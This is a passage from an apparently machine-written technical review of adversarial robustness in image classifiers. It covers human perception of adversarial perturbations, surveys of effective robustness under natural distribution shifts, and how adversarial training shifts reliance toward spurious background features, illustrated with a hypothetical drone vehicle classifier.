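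CLIP copes with missing cues nearly as well as people do in this test, but it also responds to patterns that mean nothing to them. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until CLIP rated it a much closer match to "a photo of a bedroom" than real photographs usually are to a short description. The result still looked like noise. The same method worked with a string of random letters in place of the description.

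### Perturbations that people can recognize

Tsipras and colleagues observed in 2018 that large perturbations look like noise when the attack targets a standard network, whereas attacking an adversarially trained network to get the label "dog" often produces something like a muzzle or fur. Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on patterns that a small change can reverse, so raising its score for "dog" takes a larger, coordinated change. If the remaining patterns look meaningful to people, the ones that training removed were probably less like the patterns people use.

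Moderate robustness may not be enough to produce this effect. When Salvatore and colleagues grew images from noise for a CIFAR-10 model with 43.21% robust accuracy, none of the ten classes gave a recognizable picture. A model with 71.07% robust accuracy gave a recognizable horse, dog and deer. The researchers judged the images themselves rather than testing them with participants.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested such perturbations on people recruited online. (ANNs are artificial neural networks.) Participants saw an animal photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories. The L2 budget was 30, ten times the budget Ilyas and colleagues used on similar photographs. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would shift each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255.

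When images were perturbed to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, under the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. Results were much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste does not explain the errors.

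Perturbations made for a standard ResNet-50 hardly affected people's answers, while the other kind changed them under the same L2 limit. This contrast is good evidence for claim 2. However, perturbations of equal L2 size are not necessarily equally visible, and people may fail to use some of the fine detail in the standard network's perturbations because they cannot see it.

If attacks on robust models can change what people see, some of the mistakes counted in a robustness test may not be mistakes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that the team's best model got wrong. They counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most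 of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model.

The team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46% over all 10,000 attacked images, assuming people would correctly label every image the model got right. They also projected that model accuracy would level off near 90% with more data and computing power. On this estimate, a model with 75% robust accuracy is about 15 points below human performance, rather than the 25 points it would be if people scored 100%. Excluding the invalid images raised their own model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

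Three raters from one research team are too few to estimate the ceiling precisely. The comparison is also uneven, because the attack searched for the model's weaknesses, not the raters'. And the ceiling comes from attacks on a robust model, which tend to produce changes that people recognize. When a standard model fails on nearly every attacked image, invalid images cannot explain many of its errors.

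### Slight effects on human choices

Perturbations made mostly for standard networks can also influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an extra layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its range, which is enough for a person to notice but not enough to change how they classify the image when they have unlimited time.

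Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more errors on the perturbed pictures than on control pictures, which had the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down perturbation adds the same amount of clutter but almost never fools a network. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and participant numbers, probably from the same data. The error rate there rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

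The perturbation could have caused those extra errors by covering up important details, such as the edge of a cat's face. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures that matched neither answer, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the only choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the attacker's label more than half the time for all three pairs of labels. The bias was clear in their faster answers but not in the slowest third.

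Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and reduced the maximum perturbation to between 2/255 and 16/255. In their most convincing experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette. One copy had a perturbation aimed at "cat" and the other had one aimed at "truck". They judged which copy looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their choices from the same pair changed with the question, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy could not explain the results.

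People chose the answer the perturbation was designed to produce about 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. In a separate test where participants named what a picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255.

People do make some use of these patterns, so the strict form of claim 2 is false. But they give the patterns so little weight that the patterns affect their choices only when the visible object can't help them choose. This weaker version of the claim still explains why a change that flips a network's answer usually doesn't change a person's.

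A forced choice can also make people seem more like networks than they are. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested people on adversarial images, including abstract patterns that networks confidently label as familiar objects. In one experiment, people chose among 48 labels, and nearly 90% of participants matched the network more often than guessing would predict. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out that a participant could count as beating chance by matching the network on just two of the 48 images. They calculated that blindfolded participants would have scored 45% on this measure. On average, people matched the network on about 10% of images, compared with 2% expected from guessing.

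Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong answers that people could choose from. For one image, a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were three other things that might contain such a curve (a lighter, a missile and a table lamp). With alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the network on images of this kind 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With randomly chosen alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People were using a visible hint to rule out poor answers, while the network was over 99% confident in one label out of 1,000.

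The omelette experiment could work in a similar way. A hint of fur might make one copy seem more like a cat than a truck without anyone seeing a cat in it. People would still be using the pattern, but only as a weak clue. In a related experiment, people preferred perturbations from a network whose changes lay more along object edges. This fits Springer and colleagues' idea that some brittle features respond to small parts of visible patterns, although edge strength was only weakly correlated with people's choices.

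### Robust models that still disagree with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether adversarial training makes a network classify images as people do, as the recognizable perturbations might suggest. They took four of the most robust ImageNet models and used an image-generating network to search for pictures to which two of the models confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

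None of the four models was clearly closer to people than the others. On pictures designed to make two models give opposite answers, each model agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The models' low figures are less significant than they seem, because a person must agree with exactly one of two models that give opposite answers, so the average over the four models has to be 50%.

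A better comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share a different set of categories either. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more.

These pictures are new images rather than small changes to photographs, so a model can disagree with people about them and still resist every perturbation within its budget. Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable near the training photographs but doesn't constrain how it classifies images far from them. It may stop the network from using many patterns that people don't use, without making it use the ones people do. A buyer who wants the drone's classifier to make the same judgments as an analyst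 would have to test that separately.

### Real regularities and artefacts

A pattern that people never use may still be good evidence of what is in a picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate had treated brittle patterns as either signal or noise. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that some of these patterns are more than noise, because they help classify new photographs. But such patterns could also be artefacts, or by-products of how a camera, a network or a brain processes its input.

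Artefacts can be useful for prediction. A lens flare shows where the light is, although it comes from the lens rather than the scene. The philosopher Buckner gives another example. When he lived in Germany, light flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision. He had no other auras while living there, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it.

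Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes and can see real contrasts in one another's plumage that most people cannot. People's failure to understand a pattern therefore doesn't show whether it is a real regularity or an artefact. The formal definition of "non-robust" refers only to labels and small perturbations. It leaves open whether anyone can understand the feature, so Buckner blurs a distinction when he writes that the term means "incomprehensible to humans".

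Buckner proposes three ways to tell whether a pattern is an artefact. Researchers can catalogue artefacts and trace them to their causes, as they did with the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images. They can look for the same pattern with several different methods, because an artefact of one method should not appear in the others. Or they can intervene, as when someone who sees a migraine aura while looking at a forest takes medicine that stops the aura. The forest doesn't change, which shows that the aura wasn't part of it.

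The second approach gives mixed results for non-robust features. Li and colleagues found that these features lose much of their usefulness when a network learns without labels, which suggests that some are artefacts of one kind of training. But human vision is another independent method, and people learn what cats look like largely from seeing cats rather than compressed photographs. A camera artefact therefore has no obvious reason to look like a cat to them, so the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found is modest evidence that some of the signal comes from the cats themselves.

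A tester could check the drone's classifier by photographing the same vehicles with a second camera. If the classifier relies on the first camera's compression blocks, its accuracy should fall, whether or not an analyst can see the blocks. If it relies on a faint but real property of a tank's surface, its accuracy should hold as long as the second camera can also record that property. Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. If the drone will only carry the first camera, the blocks are a useful clue, although an intruder on the data link could alter them to change the label.

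## Surveys of many models under natural shifts

If claim 3 is right that natural shifts disturb the same patterns as small perturbations, classifiers that withstand small perturbations should also be more accurate on images from new places, cameras and viewpoints. Researchers can test this by surveying many models, even if they don't know which patterns each model uses.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

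Good classifiers tend to do well on every set of photographs, which can produce a correlation even if claim 3 is false. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) measured this tendency with more than 3,000 models of many kinds. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary test images explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, the set of new photographs that resembles CIFAR-10. Among 162 satellite-image classifiers trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013, ordinary accuracy explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on pictures from 2016 to 2018, in the region where each classifier did worst.

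Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that removes this effect. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ordinary test images and acc₂ its accuracy on shifted ones. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. To find β, Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy x to logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fit a straight line through the standard models.

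In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another's falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line for standard models is logit(β(x)) = logit(x) − 0.6, where the 0.6 is an invented figure. The line predicts accuracies under the shift of 68.7% for the first model and 83.2% for the second. Subtracting these from the actual accuracies gives effective robustness of +6.3 and −7.2 percentage points.

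The second model is still right slightly more often on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore add a measure called relative robustness,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the model that results when someone takes steps to make f robust. If an engineer had turned the 90% model into the 80% one, τ would be −1 point. A drone operator should want both measures to be positive, since a method can raise effective robustness while making the classifier worse on every kind of image.

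### Two hundred ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Of the models, 78 were standard and 86 used a method meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or training on distorted pictures. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Other natural shifts used single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YTBB, or photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified (ImageNet-A).

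They also attacked the models with projected gradient descent (PGD) at four small budgets, none above 2/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2, and averaged the resulting accuracies. The table gives the correlation between effective robustness to each natural shift and effective robustness to synthetic changes, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none. It leaves out the standard models because they define the trend line.

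| Natural shift | Small perturbations | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-Vid, single frames | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| YTBB, single frames | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-Vid, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| YTBB, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.70 | 0.52 |

For the first three shifts, resistance to small perturbations is not a useful predictor of robustness. Taori and colleagues concluded that there was often "little to no transfer of robustness" from synthetic to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but it helped only sometimes and by small amounts. The best such model lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6.

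Effective robustness to brightness changes correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at 0.56, the highest correlation for any synthetic change, but the relationship may not be causal. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, close to the −0.36 of a similar network trained without such images. Some other property of the models probably affects both results.

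### Video frames and drawings

The high correlations in the last two rows are this survey's best evidence for claim 3. For these tests, people first checked that neighbouring video frames looked alike. A model then got credit only if it correctly labelled a central frame and all of its similar neighbours, up to 20 of them. These tests resemble an attack because the changes are small and a single error is enough to fail.

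Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the ImageNet-Vid version and 4.9 points on the YTBB version. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50, by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid and 0.7 points on YTBB. The adversarially trained versions change their labels less from frame to frame, but they misclassify so many central frames that they make more errors overall. On these figures, an operator who wanted steady labels from the drone's video would still get more correct ones from the standard network.

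Drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects are a less clear exception. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 pictures of such renditions in a test set called ImageNet-R. When Taori and colleagues added it to their survey, one adversarially trained model improved on both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. The model also contained special layers for removing noise, which may explain part of the improvement. Across all the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness on ImageNet-R and robustness to attacks was only 0.30.

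Hendrycks and colleagues tested a different adversarially trained model, a ResNet-50, and found that it did worse than the standard version:

| ResNet-50 trained with | Error on ordinary photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| Two methods of distorting training images | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

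The adversarially trained network makes the most errors on the renditions, but a ranking by gap alone would put it first. Its gap is small because it makes three times as many errors on ordinary photographs.

### Which synthetic gains carry over

The last row of that table shows that synthetic robustness can help with natural shifts. DeepAugment and AugMix distort training images in varied ways. Together they cut the error on renditions by more than 10 points and hardly changed the error on ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs with real blur. They found that every method that helped with synthetic corruptions also helped with these photographs, and argued that synthetic corruptions are therefore a good stand-in for real ones.

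Taori and colleagues confirmed DeepAugment's gain on renditions but found that it gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups' measurements mostly agree, but the groups dispute which natural shifts should count. Training on distorted pictures seems to help when the shift changes texture or sharpness, as the distortions do.

Training on distorted images made little difference when networks were tested on pictures from a new country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognize types of shop from Google Street View pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The standard network's error rate was 27.2% on new pictures from the same countries and 56.7% on pictures from France, where buildings and shopfronts look different. Four other networks, each trained with a different kind of distorted image, had error rates between 55.4% and 59.3% on the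 French pictures.

The standard network's error rate rose only from 27.2% to 28.6% on pictures from an older camera. If the network relied heavily on brittle patterns specific to one camera, its error rate should have risen more. But both cameras belonged to Google's system and may process pictures in similar ways, so a different manufacturer's camera could have a larger effect.

These results support tests of blur and noise more than tests of small perturbations, because most of the methods that helped are not designed to resist worst-case changes to pixels.

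### Surveys on CIFAR-10

Croce and colleagues found that, among the CIFAR-10 models collected for RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, on common corruptions and on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but pictures from another source. This correlation seems to support claim 3, but they also noted that the more robust models often had higher ordinary accuracy. They did not subtract the effect of ordinary accuracy, so their analysis cannot show that robustness helps by itself.

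*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 models, most of them trained to resist small perturbations, under natural shifts and common corruptions. On CIFAR-10, there was no evident linear relationship between robust accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted images. On ImageNet, the relationship was weak.

The individual results show why a raw correlation can mislead. These are accuracies in percent for five of the CIFAR-10 models, where the shifted figure gives equal weight to natural shifts and common corruptions:

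| Model trained to resist | Ordinary images | Attacked, 8/255 | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbations (A) | 93.3 | 70.8 | 76.0 |
| Small perturbations (B) | 87.2 | 62.7 | 69.2 |
| Small perturbations (C) | 87.5 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| Small perturbations (D) | 83.3 | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| Common corruptions (E) | 96.6 | 1.0 | 83.5 |

From model D to model A, robust accuracy and shifted accuracy both rise, but ordinary accuracy rises by nearly as much as shifted accuracy. Models B and C have almost the same ordinary accuracy, and B is 6 points more robust but 1 point less accurate on shifted images. OODRobustBench lists 20 CIFAR-10 models built to resist L-infinity attacks, with robust accuracies from 43% to 71%. All of them lose 16 to 19 points of accuracy under the shifts.

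Model E loses only 13 points and has the highest shifted accuracy of the five, but it fails on 99% of attacked images, so a buyer who chose by the attack results would reject it. Half of its shifted score comes from common corruptions, which its training targeted, so the table overstates its advantage under natural shifts.

Robust accuracy did predict robust accuracy elsewhere. The survey attacked shifted images as well as ordinary ones, and the two scores were almost perfectly related across models. For natural shifts on CIFAR-10, the fitted line is

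robust accuracy on shifted images = 0.64 × robust accuracy on ordinary images − 6.3.

A model that withstands attacks on 50% of ordinary images would thus withstand them on about 26% of shifted ones. For the drone, a digital test on desert pictures might help predict how well the classifier would withstand an intruder on the data link over new terrain, though its robustness there would be much lower. The prediction is less reliable for other kinds of attack. For CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy explained 98% of the variation in robustness to larger L-infinity changes and 74% for L2 changes. It explained only 10% for the StAdv attack, which shifts parts of the picture slightly instead of changing pixel values within a budget.

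### Models trained on large, varied data

The opposite combination is also common, in which a model handles natural shifts well but remains fragile to small perturbations. The best-known candidates are CLIP and similar models, which learn from pictures and captions from the web. They can classify a picture without special training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a tank". Early studies reported that these models had large gains in effective robustness.

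*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that those gains depend on which images are used as the ordinary test. The early studies used ImageNet, which is unfamiliar to a model trained on captioned web images. Such a model scores relatively low on ImageNet, so the trend line predicts a low score on shifted images, and the model easily beats it. When Shi and colleagues instead used images from a CLIP model's training source as the ordinary test, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

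Their solution was to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies:

β(x, y) = expit( w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b ).

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ordinary test sets, the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting many models, and expit is the inverse of the logit. For CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned pictures from the LAION collection, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. For stronger published models trained on LAION, it fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. The method requires knowing what each model was trained on, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial models with private training data.

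This correction changes only the explanation of CLIP's performance. A drone operator who wants correct labels in snow would still benefit from a model trained on many snowy pictures, even if it has no effective robustness.

Training on more varied data helps much less against small perturbations than against natural shifts. The two ImageNet surveys include two versions of a network called ResNeXt-101, one trained only on ImageNet and the other trained first on about a billion Instagram pictures. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the Instagram pictures cut the error rate on ImageNet-R's renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%. In Taori and colleagues' tests, they raised average accuracy under attack only from 25.4% to 30.1%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Instagram contains many drawings and other renditions, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a shift for the second version, which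 strengthens the point that a model can learn to handle new kinds of picture and stay fragile.

Current models that take both images and text are still fragile, as the October 2026 transfer attack on commercial models showed. An attacker with full access to such a model would probably do better.

More recent work has followed single networks through training, which avoids comparing models that differ in many ways. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, started with a vision transformer, a type of network now widely used for images, that had been trained on 14 million pictures. They adapted it to new tasks with seven training methods, producing 231 models, and tested them repeatedly during training. On one set of 256 object classes, accuracy under attack at 1/255 typically rose to about 25% in the first 400 steps and then fell to about 10%,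 while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90%.

Accuracy under natural shift, by contrast, rose and then levelled off, closely following ordinary accuracy. The team measured it by training the network on one style of picture, such as clip art, and testing it on others, such as photographs. If natural shifts mainly disturbed the brittle patterns the network was learning, accuracy on the other styles should have fallen as the network became more fragile. The comparison would be stronger if the team had used the same task and images for both the attacks and the shifts.

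### A test that nearly every standard model fails

Small-perturbation tests also do little to help a buyer choose among standard models, because nearly all such models fail at the usual budgets. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained standard networks on four collections of images and tested them on a kind of picture absent from training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures ranged from 44% to 80%, depending on the collection. Under attack with a budget of 2/255, it was between 0% and 0.34% for all four.

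A likelihood ratio shows how little such a failure should change a buyer's opinion. It is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if it is false. Suppose that a standard classifier is either brittle, meaning that it will lose much of its accuracy in snow, or sound. As an illustration with invented figures, let 99% of brittle classifiers and 97% of sound ones fail the perturbation test. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then

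0.99 / 0.97 ≈ 1.02.

A buyer who began with a 50% probability that the classifier was brittle should now put it at 0.99/(0.99 + 0.97), or about 50.5%.

On the same figures, a pass would be more informative than a failure. Only 1% of brittle classifiers pass, compared with 3% of sound ones, so a pass would lower the probability of brittleness from 50% to 25%. But only one classifier in 50 would pass. In practice, most models that pass do so because they were adversarially trained against that kind of attack. The calculation does not apply to these models, and the surveys give little reason to think that they are sounder in new places.

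The tester could use a smaller budget, so that some standard models pass. If 60% of brittle classifiers and 30% of sound ones then failed, a failure would raise the probability of brittleness from 50% to 67%. With Taori and colleagues' small budgets, standard models did spread out, from about 15% to 37% average accuracy under attack. These examples, in percent except for the last column, suggest that the resulting order is not very useful:

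| Standard model | Ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 24.1 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 21.2 | −0.8 |
| FixResNet-50 | 79.0 | 15.3 | −0.7 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.2 | 37.1 | −0.6 |

AlexNet does better under attack than ResNet-50, although its ordinary accuracy is 20 points lower. EfficientNet-B4 is more than twice as accurate under attack as FixResNet-50, but their effective robustness is almost the same. Crawford and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can also score better under a small attack budget merely because it has fewer quirks of its own.

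Ordinary accuracy already predicts standard models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so a perturbation test can add very little there. It could be more valuable where that prediction fails. Miller and colleagues found such a case in tissue slides from different hospitals, which use different stains and scanners. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one. A buyer would badly need another test in this case, but a correlation measured on everyday photographs cannot show whether a perturbation test would work.

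### What confounding leaves open

The surveys are strong evidence against claim 3 as a general rule for prediction. They are weaker evidence about cause, because the models differ in many ways besides their resistance to small perturbations.

Effective robustness subtracts the effect of ordinary accuracy, which gives adversarially trained models an odd comparison group. Adversarial training lowered one ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76% to 62%, so the measure compares it with standard models that score about 62%, mostly small or old networks such as SqueezeNet and AlexNet. If the ResNet-50 beats them on video frames, the reason could be its better design rather than its training.

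A correlation near zero could also result from two real effects that cancel out. Adversarial training might help by removing brittle patterns that fail on shifted images, and hurt by removing others that still work on them. Ilyas and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10.1 suggest that some brittle patterns still work under a mild shift. Models that use these patterns would be more accurate on both ordinary and shifted images. ImageNetV2 is a similarly mild shift, and patterns that work on it might fail under a harsher one.

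The surveys also cannot separate the effects of brittle patterns from those of spurious features. A training set of a billion pictures probably includes tanks on sand, snow and grass, so a network trained on it is less likely to associate tanks with sand. That alone could make the network more accurate on tanks in snow, even if it still relied on all the same brittle patterns. Only a controlled training experiment can show whether those patterns contribute to errors under natural shift.

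## What happens to other failures when a model is trained to resist small perturbations

The surveys compare models that differ in many ways. A more controlled test is to train the same network with and without adversarial training. If claim 3 is right that natural shifts disturb the same brittle patterns as small perturbations, the adversarially trained version should lose less accuracy under shift. Adversarial training improves accuracy under some shifts but lowers it under others, including changes of background.

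### Why an attack can push a model towards the background

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) begins with a linear model that predicts a number Y from a list of features x. Some features are core, meaning that they determine Y. The others are spurious, meaning that they correlate with the core features in the training data but add no information about Y once the core features are known.

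Suppose the model has weights w and an attacker can change x by up to ε in some Lp norm. The largest squared error the attacker can cause is

( |Y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_q )², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The attack therefore acts as a penalty on large weights, and the attacker's norm decides how to measure them. Against an L2 attacker, q is 2 and the penalty uses the L2 norm of the weights. Against an L-infinity attacker, q is 1 and the penalty uses the sum of their absolute sizes. For normally distributed data, the average loss under attack is

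L(w) = (1 − 2/π)·σ² + ( √(2/π)·σ + ε‖w‖_q )²,

where σ² is the model's average squared error without an attack. Adversarial training accepts a larger σ in return for smaller weights.

As an invented example, suppose a drone's training data contain a core feature, the vehicle's shape, and a spurious one, the amount of sand, which nearly always agree. A model with weights of 1 on shape and 0 on sand makes nearly the same predictions as one with 0.5 on each. An L2 attack of size ε can change the first model's prediction by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to split the perturbation between two features. Adversarial training therefore favors the second model, even though it depends on sand.

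An L-infinity attacker can move every feature by the full ε, without splitting a budget among them. It can therefore move both models' predictions by ε, so using sand brings no advantage. But if the sand feature varies over a range three times as wide as the shape feature, a weight of 1/3 on sand has the same effect on the prediction as a weight of 1 on shape. The attacker can then move the prediction of a model that uses only sand by just ε/3. In this theory, training against L-infinity attacks increases reliance on spurious features only when those features have a larger scale than the core ones.

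Moayeri and colleagues calculated the weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. With L2 attacks, allowing larger perturbations increased the spurious features' share of the squared weights. With L-infinity attacks, this happened only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they weakened the link between spurious and core features in the test data, performance always fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

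This fits the earlier model by Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training made a classifier give up many weak features for one strong one. In both models, adversarial training favours features that take a larger perturbation to change, whether or not they determine the label. Sand that fills most of a picture could be harder to change than the outline of a small tank. However, the theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is more realistic for backgrounds than for, say, the colour of the vehicle.

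### Twenty networks on new backgrounds

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s, all adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). Five networks of each architecture were trained against L2 attacks, with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and the other five against L-infinity attacks, with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. An L2 budget of 5, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each colour value by about 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

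Adversarial training lowered these networks' ordinary accuracy, from 75.8% for the standard ResNet-50 to 56.1% at the largest L2 budget. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy under shift by its ordinary accuracy. On the common corruptions of ImageNet-C, this ratio was roughly the same for all networks. On ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. They concluded that adversarial training does extra harm only when a shift breaks a spurious correlation, which noise and blur don't do because they degrade the object and the background alike.

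The ObjectNet ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because less accurate standard models also tend to have lower ratios. Effective robustness uses a fitted line instead for this reason. Suppose that line subtracts 1.8 from the logit of ordinary accuracy, an invented figure that would lower the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about 42 points. It would predict 34% on ObjectNet for a standard model with 75.8% ordinary accuracy and 17% for one with 56.1%. The ratio would be 0.45 for the first model and 0.31 for the second, although neither was adversarially trained. The ImageNet-C result covers only noise, blur and digital distortions, not fog.

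Tests that change only the background are more convincing. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. One version takes the background from another picture of the same class, and the other takes it from a random picture. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network depends on matching backgrounds. The ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

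Waterbirds pastes land birds and water birds onto pictures of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds have the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network fixed, trained a new final layer on this data, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched test pictures. The table counts the adversarially trained networks whose gap was larger than that of the standard network with the same architecture:

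| Test | Trained against L2 attacks | Trained against L-infinity attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The L2 result is consistent. The gaps grew almost steadily with the budget, and five other architectures, each trained with an L2 budget of 3, showed the same pattern. The L-infinity result held in only 11 of 20 comparisons, which is hardly more than chance, so these tests give little reason to think that training against L-infinity attacks generally makes networks depend more on backgrounds. A greater loss of ordinary accuracy in the L2 networks does not explain the difference, because each had about the same ordinary accuracy as one of the L-infinity networks.

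Another set of tests added noise to either the object or the rest of the picture and compared the damage. Networks trained with larger L2 budgets were relatively less sensitive to noise on the object. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks showed this effect with ten classes but not with 1,000. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 classes than between ten, which would make background features smaller in scale. That agrees with their theory, but they did not measure the scale. The theory also can't explain why some wider ResNet-50s depended less on backgrounds after training against L-infinity attacks than the standard version did.

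The L2 results suggest that adversarial training on desert photographs could make the drone's classifier more likely to fail over snow. The training would remove some of the brittle patterns the classifier uses and make it rely more on sand.

### A spurious feature that raises robust accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse, adding a spurious feature to see how it affected robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures by raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, making most pictures from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener. They trained standard ResNet-18s on these pictures, varying how often the tint matched the class group, up to 95% of the time. They then attacked the models on test pictures with the same tints.

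Robust accuracy was higher when the tint was more reliable. Ordinary accuracy rose too, but the difference in accuracy between the most and least reliable tints was up to four times as large under attack. Making pictures brighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

The size of the tint explains this. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 is only about an eighth of the tint's 0.25, so a small perturbation cannot turn a red tint into a green one. The tint is a spurious but robust feature, and a network that uses it has already narrowed ten classes to five before the attack begins.

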